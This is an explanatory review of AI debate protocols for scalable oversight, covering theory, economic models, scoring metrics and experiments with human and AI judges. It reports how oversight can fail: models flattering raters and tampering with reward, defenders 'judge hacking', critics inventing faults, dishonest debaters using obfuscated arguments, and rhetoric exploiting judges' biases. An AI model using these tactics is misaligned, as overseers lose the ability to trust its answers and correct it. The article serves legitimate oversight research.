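# How much disagreement between AI critics and defenders improves oversight in debate protocols

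## What is a debate protocol, and what can "more disagreement" mean?

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a less capable model, who decides whether the answer is right. Researchers study these protocols as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this use of debate in 2018. Most direct evidence on how strongly the models should oppose each other dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes largely from tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics and programming.

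The need for debate comes from the way developers train language models. People, or models acting as raters in their place, rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give examples of work where raters may struggle: checking a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, checking a literature review takes a lot of time, and spotting a race condition (a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order) takes careful reasoning. A rater who misses a flaw ends up rewarding it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite evidence that models can start by flattering the rater, a simple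 way to exploit such mistakes, and progress to tampering with their own reward.

In a debate protocol, the defender gives an answer and argues for it, the critic examines the answer and may attack it, and the judge reads the exchange and decides. Published work often calls the defender the proposer, prover, generator or Alice, and the critic Bob. Sam Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, described a version in his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* in which a human judge states their confidence in each of two answers, and training rewards each model according to the judge's confidence in its side. Most later experiments use a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 to save money and run trials faster, but they consider it a key uncertainty whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments. Results with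 AI judges may therefore not hold for human judges.

### One exchange, from answer to verdict

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. The defender submits a program that starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever a larger number appears. The critic objects that for the list −3, −1 the program returns 0, when the right answer is −1. In the rebuttal, a later turn in which one side answers the other's points, the defender replies that lists in such tasks hold positive numbers. The judge finds no such restriction in the task, works through the program on the critic's list, gets 0, and rules the program incorrect. Checking that case took the judge much less skill than finding it would have.

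Real exchanges are messier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) published transcripts of models arguing over competitive-programming tasks before weaker AI judges. In one case, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic correctly identified the input on which the program failed, but misreported its output as 0. The judge drew up a table that attributed to the program a special rule for the input 0, which the code does not contain, and accepted the answer with a stated confidence of 0.99.

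A different judge did better on a task about trees, the branching structures programmers use to organise data. The program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*, or report that no such tree exists. It treated totals as low as *n* as achievable. The critic argued that the smallest achievable total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The judge rederived this bound and then tried a case that neither side had run, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program builds a tree for this case, but no tree of three nodes has a total below 5, so the judge rejected the program. Without a critic, the same judge had approved it after tracing the program on the sample inputs and one trivial case.

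Critics also make mistakes. In a third transcript, the program was correct, but the critic traced it by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and claimed that it printed −1 instead of 3. The defender pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. An objection like this looks as specific as a correct one, so a judge who does not redo the trace has no good way to tell them apart.

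### What researchers compare debate with

To find out whether the critic contributes anything, researchers need a condition without one. The usual choice is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. Arnesen and colleagues added a tougher comparison called double consultancy, in which two models argue for different answers without seeing each other's claims, and the judge reads both sets of speeches together. Since the judge hears both sides either way, any gap between double consultancy and debate comes from the models answering each other. Elasky and colleagues use the same name for a setup in which each of two consultants writes and defends its own answer, so the two answers need not conflict.

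Much then depends on whether a model chooses its position or is assigned one, which it must defend even if it would itself conclude otherwise. In the standard consultancy of Kenton and colleagues (2024), every question comes up twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Their alternative, open consultancy, includes only cases where the consultant defends the answer the model would give if asked directly. Their open debate applies the same rule to the defender and assigns the opposite answer to its opponent. In both, they selected these cases afterwards from transcripts with assigned sides, so no model actually chose its side. They left to future work a version in which both debaters choose and may agree. Elasky and colleagues ran a similar protocol, in which the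 defender writes its own answer and the critic declares whether it agrees.

An audience member at Bowman's talk asked why researchers would want to assign positions, since peer reviewers look hard for faults in a paper without having to argue for claims they disbelieve. Bowman replied that many arrangements like this work for people because we are confident they believe what they choose to argue for. He did not want to assume this of language models, and thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect. He expected models to get more leeway once debates move from two-choice questions to open-ended ones.

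Some experiments also hide material from the judge, which is called information asymmetry. In Arnesen and colleagues' reading-comprehension debates, the debaters can read a short story, but the AI judge sees only the passages they quote. This is an easy way to imitate a gap in expertise, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the judge does better with two debaters than with one, that may be mainly because two debaters quote more of the story, rather than because they disagree. In mathematics or programming, the judge usually sees the whole problem and answer but lacks the ability to check them.

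All of this differs from multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange answers over a few rounds and settle on a joint one, often by majority vote. The aim there is to improve the group's answer, and no outside supervisor makes the decision. The procedure ends once the models agree, whereas a judge who sees a defender and a critic agree still has to work out whether both are wrong.

### Five ways to vary disagreement

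"More disagreement" could describe any of the following changes to a debate protocol, and each of them can vary while the others stay fixed.

- The rules can oblige the critic to object to every answer, or let it endorse an answer it finds correct.
- The instructions can be more or less hostile. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, wrote two sets for their critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt tells it to confirm a correct solution and otherwise to name the one error that changes the result. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asks for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. A critic that finds no error under this prompt must not call the solution correct, and points the judge to the part that most needs checking.
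- Either side may or may not have the right to concede once the argument has begun. The critics of Elasky and colleagues choose their side freely but cannot leave it mid-debate, so freedom to agree at the start does not imply freedom to give in later.
- The critic can be a more capable model, or a more heavily optimised one. A cheap way to optimise it is best-of-*n* selection, which means sampling *n* critiques and keeping the one that the judge scores highest.
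- Training can set the two models against each other. Kenton and colleagues in 2026 gave the defender a reward *r*, the share of eight verdicts from an AI judge that went its way, and the critic 1 − *r*. Apart from penalties for running over the word limit or breaking the required format, whatever one side gained the other lost.

Adversarial pressure here means how strongly the rules, instructions and training together push the two models to oppose each other and win. It need not behave like a single setting that can be turned up or down. Hostile instructions don't make a critic better at finding real errors. A more capable critic may find more of them even under mild instructions, but it may also write more convincing false objections.

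The changes can also interfere with one another. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, critics trained under the Honest Broker prompt became as adversarial as those trained under the Incentive-Aligned prompt, because training rewarded them only for defeating the defender. So an experiment that varies a prompt's wording without any training is weak evidence of how that prompt will work after training. Likewise, a finding that critics should be free to agree doesn't show whether a stronger critic would help.

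### How to tell whether the judge has improved

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. It works well when the judge chooses between two answers in random order, exactly one of them correct, because a judge with no idea which is correct then scores about 50%, but badly when the judge must approve or reject a single answer and most answers are right.

Take 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. One judge approves everything. Another checks the work and makes some mistakes.

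| | Approves everything | Checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.51 |

Both judges score 80%, but the first judge's verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. The two measures in the bottom rows show this difference. Both are calculated from the same four counts: true positives (TP, right answers accepted), true negatives (TN, wrong answers rejected), false positives (FP, wrong answers accepted) and false negatives (FN, right answers rejected).

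Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. For the verdict "right", F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For the verdict "wrong", TN replaces TP. The approving judge gets 160/180, or 0.89, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, which averages to 0.44. The checking judge gets 0.86 and 0.62, which averages to 0.74. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because a protocol can change how readily a judge approves answers, and a judge could score well on plain accuracy by defaulting to the more common verdict.

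Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in 2026 for similar reasons:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The score runs from −1 to 1. A judge who is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If a judge never rejects anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

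A single score still doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances matter more when the verdicts serve as rewards, because they teach a model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from good work. False rejections still do harm, and a critic that invents faults causes more of them. Elasky and colleagues report false acceptances as a share of all answers, so the approving judge in the table would have a rate of 20%, even though it accepts 100% of the wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) separate the two kinds of mistake by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the defender had chosen the right answer and cases where it had chosen the wrong one.

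The judge's accuracy is also separate from the defender's. When researchers train the defender on the judge's verdicts, they ultimately want it to answer correctly more often, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) tracked its share of correct answers alongside the judge's MCC and the reward. The training algorithm optimizes only the reward, so a defender that learns what fools the judge can earn more reward while its answers get worse. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues take a falling MCC during training as the sign of it. A critic can also hack the judge by winning approval for false objections. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so they measured the quality of verdicts on a fixed set of answers. They state that better verdicts do not guarantee a better model after training on them.

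## Why should opposition between two models help a judge at all?

In the example of the program meant to find the largest number in a list, the judge could check the critic's objection far more easily than find the flaw alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a game on this difference. A human judge picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a model's opponent should be able to expose a false answer, so honesty is the best way to win. Irving et al. treat the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

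"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models advising a judge on where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska, and the second suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only a few of the considerations that bear on the choice. A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both sides choose their best reply at every turn, the side that wins should also be the one that the whole tree favours.

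In this design, the two models have opposed rewards but may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage over a courtroom, since neither model has to argue for something false. Later experiments that assign opposite answers to the two sides therefore add a kind of opposition that the original proposal did not require.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve, offers a way to measure what the second model adds. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can answer the class of questions known as P. If one model supplies supporting material *x*, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. This larger class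 is NP. A second model can then attack *x* with a reply *y*, and the answer to question *q* is yes when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some *x* convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further round adds another pair of moves to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

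The theorem compares a judge who hears two opposed models with a judge who hears one model or none. It assumes the models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In their only experiment, which was small, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Their competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

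### Halving a dispute over 1,024 numbers

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can shrink a huge problem by having two models argue over a count of prime numbers. The same method works for a long addition. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,200, but the defender claims 51,207. The defender must state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Say the defender gives 25,600 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,607 for the second, which should also be 25,600. The critic picks the second half, and the defender has to split it into two subtotals of 256 numbers each. After ten halvings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), one number is left, and the defender has claimed that this number, the 700th entry, is 57. The judge looks it up, sees 50 and rules against the defender.

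The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one entry. Spreading the error over several entries would not help the defender, because the subtotals would still have to add up to a wrong total. A critic who attacks a correct total also fails, because every path leads to an entry that matches the list.

The critic, though, needs the correct subtotals to pick the half containing the error each time. If the error is in a single entry, a critic choosing halves at random would reach it once in 1,024 attempts on average.

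In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how few bits of such an exchange the judge has to read. In their version, the defender writes out every step of a calculation, the critic names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation made of *s* logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits: log₂(*s*) to read which gate the critic named, one for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. With about a million gates, the judge needs 23 bits. For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These figures count queries, and a single query could still require a good deal of thought from a person. The proofs assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who reads each bit correctly.

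The critic in this protocol may accept the whole calculation. Forcing it to object would do no harm, because the theorems assume a judge who never makes mistakes. Such a judge would check the disputed step, find it correct and rule for the defender. But the main danger of forced objections is that they mislead the judge, so we can't use the theorems to decide whether a critic should have to object.

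### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The halving works because the critic can add. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which wrong arguments defeat a critic as capable as the defender. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. If a number *x* is the product of two very large primes, both models can learn from a quick test that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest defender claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers below it into intervals, and asserts that each interval contains no factor of *x*.

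The critic knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but it would have to factor *x* to identify which one, and factoring is so hard that RSA encryption relies on its difficulty. The defender again divides whichever interval the critic picks, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that does not divide *x*, so the judge rules for the wrong side.

A more hostile critic would not help, because the critic already wants to win and already knows that the answer is wrong. The judge also cannot simply accept the objection that there must be a flaw somewhere, since a critic could say the same about any long, correct argument. Arguments of this kind appeared unprompted in the experiments Barnes reported, so they may well turn up in practice.

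Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried one remedy in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The defender's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the critic's is one minus that probability. The defender must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check, so an honest side with limited computing time can expect the larger payoff. The drawback is the length of the argument. A model that submits a large piece of software would have to document every part so fully that the documentation already answers each plausible objection.

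### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol avoids this problem because the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, called Alice or the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. The critic, called Bob or the estimator, only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and Alice then chooses which one to examine further.

1. Bob has already given a probability for the claim in dispute, and Alice says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
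2. Alice breaks the claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the sub-claims, which covers every combination of true and false.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she can expect a reward proportional to the gap, and Bob loses the same amount.
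5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round begins from Bob's probability for it.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice says that is too low. If his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 0.9, her expected reward is proportional to the difference, 0.6. If she had said 0.3 was too high, she would expect to lose the same amount. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives her answer. If Bob tends to give correct answers higher probabilities, this first reward favours correct answers.

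Now suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every sub-claim a 0.9 chance of being true and implies that the original claim, which needs all ten, is false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to 0.01. She gains almost nothing because she would have to know more than Bob to catch him in a large error.

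Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot reliably tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. Their bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the number must stay small. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the right answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

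Bob's defence can also defeat honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 necessary steps. Bob can give each step a 0.99 probability of being correct and still maintain that the proof fails somewhere, and none of these probabilities is off by more than 0.01. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. *ρ* is about 4 for a claim decided by the majority of studies when two-thirds of them support it, and 100 for a proof with 100 necessary steps.

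Without a stable argument, an honest defender may lose, but a dishonest defender still cannot win on average. The protocol therefore allows more false rejections to limit false acceptances. For mathematics, where arguments tend to be unstable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each sub-claim.

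The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses his best reply to it. If Alice can answer the sub-claims and has a stable argument for nearly all questions, at any such equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly, where *ε* is a small error allowance. This bound is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one.

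### Checking one sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems but changes Bob's task. Alice now states an answer to every sub-claim. Bob must either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the last sub-claim.

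In their running example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a question support her. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. A random check among the 66 finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim would overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only once in 50 tries. Bob would then object that the argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity, which they show is equivalent to the earlier stability condition.

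If the sensitivity is at most *ρ* in each of *d* rounds, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough to catch the error 95% of the time. Checking every sub-claim three levels down would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. Honesty is now a dominant strategy (each side's best choice whatever the other does), and the guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can query human judgement but not look inside it.

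Bob solves an optimisation problem and draws a random number, so he does not need to know the right answer or even aim to win. The judge could in principle have an ordinary program do both tasks, and in the proof of the limit, Li and colleagues merge Bob and the judge into a single checker. The judge is protected because Alice must commit to specific claims before anyone knows which of them will be checked, and this does not require a second model that opposes her.

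A capable opponent can still help, as the addition example shows. Both subtotals must be right, so *ρ* is 2 in every round, and over ten rounds a random check does no better than picking entries from the list at random. But a critic who can add finds the error every time. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice without running into obfuscated arguments again.

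Complexity theory also offers methods that need only one model. A theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a judge who can ask random questions can check PSPACE problems using a single untrusted prover. The method requires access to the inner workings of the judge's procedure, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They also cite 2026 work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that uses one prover and treats human judgement as an oracle to consult. One version requires the result to survive errors in a small share of those judgements.

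### What economists say about rival advocates

Complexity theory takes capable debaters for granted. Economists have studied when rivalry gives people a reason to look for evidence and disclose it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assume that parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A sophisticated judge who knows what a party wants, and what evidence it could have, can learn everything from that party alone by assuming that whatever it withholds would hurt its case. If a seller won't say how many miles a car has done, the buyer assumes the mileage is high. Rivalry helps when the judge is less sceptical or less well informed. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, any mistaken decision hurts at least one of them, and that party has a reason to produce the missing fact.

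In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole model the search for evidence when searching takes effort and pay can depend only on the final decision. An investigator who searches on both sides may find a strong case for each, which leads to the same decision as finding nothing. Such pay therefore rewards a thorough search poorly. An advocate who earns more when one side wins has a clear reason to search for that side's evidence. This supports opposed rewards, such as *r* and 1 − *r* in the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues. The model compares two rivals with one neutral investigator, so it leaves open whether a milder rivalry would work as well.

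*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) comes closer to the question of how much opposition helps. In its model, several parties choose what information to generate but cannot distort the results, and the judge updates correctly on what they produce. More competition can increase or reduce what the judge learns, but it cannot reduce it if each party could produce alone any further information that all of them could produce together. Under the same condition, making the parties' interests less aligned does not leave the judge less informed. A critic too weak to find what the defender knows would not meet this condition, so stronger opposition from that critic might not help.

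All three economic models assume that nobody can forge evidence, but debating AIs can misreport it, as two of the critics in Elasky and colleagues' transcripts did. A judge who can run the program or look up a quotation has evidence closer to what the economists assume. If the judge can only rely on the debaters' claims, rivalry gives both sides a reason to invent evidence as well as to look for it.

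### Judges who make mistakes

Formal analyses of debate leave little room for a mistaken judge because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, they treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Occasional random errors would be manageable, because more judgements could average them out. Systematic errors are more serious because either side in a zero-sum game gains by exploiting them.

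Rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device designed to exploit a known bias. The devices were jargon, fallacious reasoning, sheer length and anchoring the judge on early information. Although the facts of the story stayed the same, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

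The study probably overstates how far an arbitrary trick would sway people, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy, which is a large part of a live critic's job. It remains unknown how large the effect would be in a debate where both sides can respond or both use the same tricks.

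AI judges have biases of their own. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges came from accepting wrong answers. An opponent can help correct a bias towards approval, but a defender trained against such a judge can also learn to exploit that bias.

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one defence against judges' errors. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of them is right 64.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 60%. A majority vote therefore helps against individual mistakes but does little about a bias the judges share.

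*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared ways of combining the verdicts of judges who had read a debate. When small groups of human judges voted without discussion, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with one another before giving their final individual answers, and their accuracy changed little, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. This favours independent votes, but there were few groups, and the voting figures come from a reanalysis of individual answers.

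Discussion did more damage among AI judges. In the experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were given conflicting background beliefs and had to agree on a verdict, and discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and did not have to agree. Adding more copies of one model to a jury seems much less useful than adding judges with different weaknesses.

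Wrong verdicts also do more harm when the debaters are still learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. In some problems, an ideal learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake in the long run. These are worst-case results for specially constructed problems, so they show how fragile learning from debate can be, but not how often it is that fragile.

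### Does theory point to a best amount of opposition?

The PSPACE theorem and the count of bits that the judge must read don't show how strong the opposition should be, because both assume debaters who are fully opposed and play perfectly. The economic models of 1986 and 1999 also explain why rivals can be useful without establishing how opposed they should be, although Milgrom and Roberts require interests to be sufficiently opposed, which suggests a threshold.

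Lechner and colleagues address the question more directly by letting the two debaters share a goal. Their cooperative critic still raises counter-arguments, but in good faith, to help the pair learn the correct answers. They construct problems in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This may be partly because a critic who only wants to win has no reason to choose the arguments whose verdicts would teach the pair the most. The result shows that full opposition is not always best, but it compares only the two extremes and gives no reason to expect the best protocol to lie halfway between them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents theorems on a different kind of cooperation, in which experts who disagree try to settle the matter together.

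In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against dishonest defenders depends on Bob, the critic, having more computing power than Alice, the defender, so two equally strong models would not necessarily be enough. Although their rewards are fully opposed, Bob does best by making moderate claims. Bob has to report calibrated probabilities, and a critic who always claims that everything is false would lose to an honest Alice with a stable argument.

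Irving and colleagues warned that during training, both models might learn to be honest and then lose their ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then start lying again. They suggested having models debate opponents saved from different stages of training, which would keep critics practiced at exposing lies, but noted that this is not guaranteed to work. The theory does not predict how much opposition it would take to prevent such a cycle.

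## Do human judges decide better when both sides argue to win?

In most experiments, human judges tend to reach the right answer more often after reading a debate between two opposed sides than after hearing a single advocate. The clearest advantage was ten percentage points, in an experiment where judges could rely on verified quotations. The advantage is less certain when judges must rely on the debaters' unverified claims. Almost all of these experiments only test whether having an opponent helps, so they offer little guidance on how adversarial that opponent should be.

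### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In the earliest experiments, debates did not make human judges more accurate. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published these experiments in 2022, in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and a follow-up with two-turn debates. Both used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, returned to QuALITY and found a clear benefit from debate. Their 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates from its debate team and six belonged to the research team, and the same people served as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a whole science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and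 saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. General knowledge helped little with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

A typical story ran to 27,700 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotations, so one round revealed at most 1.8% of the story. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

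*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability finally given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who would stop at 80% scores −0.32 before the penalty. Another round is worth its cost if it raises the probability to 85% (−0.23), but going from 90% to 93% gains slightly less than the 0.05 it costs. Confident mistakes are expensive: a judge who gives the wrong answer 99% scores −6.6. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their own answer, so either could gain only at the other's expense.

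The judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easier for debate to beat. However, the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, and debates were still only 68% as long as consultancies and contained 61% as much quoted text. Debate's advantage therefore can't come from the judge reading more of the story.

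The benefit of having an opponent seems to come from which passages the judge sees. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, whereas an opponent has an incentive to quote it. Elasky and colleagues likewise attribute debate's success on hidden texts to its ability to show the judge evidence from the passage. This benefit may not carry over to tasks where the judge can see all the material and lacks only the skill to check it.

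Length probably mattered too. In a third of the debates that were judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to a different answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Parrish and colleagues ended their debates after one or two turns, even if the judge needed to know more. However, the 2023 judges could also ask questions and received feedback after every debate, so comparing the 2022 and 2023 results does not show how much of the improvement came from length.

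The experiment has some weaknesses. All the participants came from one university, most were trained debaters, and the researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the first debates. By then, both the judges and the people trying to mislead them had more practice.

### Do more skilled debaters help?

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and people still judged. With human debaters, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy than they were with GPT-4. A skilled consultant is better at misleading the judge, but in a debate a skilled opponent can counter this. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often.

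Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested this idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They also used questions about stories that the judge had not read. According to Quanta Magazine, each model defended its own answer and attacked the other's over several rounds, and some judges had access to verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% without one. This 28-point gap is not comparable with the ten points that Michael and colleagues found, because the judges who scored 60% had no information from the story.

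To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues had many versions of the debaters argue against each other and gave each an Elo rating. In this system, also used in chess, a win raises a player's rating, and a win against a strong opponent raises it more. They made some debaters more persuasive through best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* arguments and keeps the one an AI judge finds most persuasive. The most persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for right answers than for wrong ones. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges decided more accurately if that debater had a higher rating.

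Khan and colleagues developed these ratings with AI judges, then had people judge more than 1,000 hours of debates. They reported that their results held for human judges, who reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. The result on persuasiveness suggests that more capable opposition can help people, at least when both sides improve together and the truth is easier to argue for. It doesn't show what would happen if only the critic became more persuasive, or if the defender learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

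### Debates about unfamiliar science

Judges often cannot rely on verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), María Victoria Carro and colleagues collected decisions from 507 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words.

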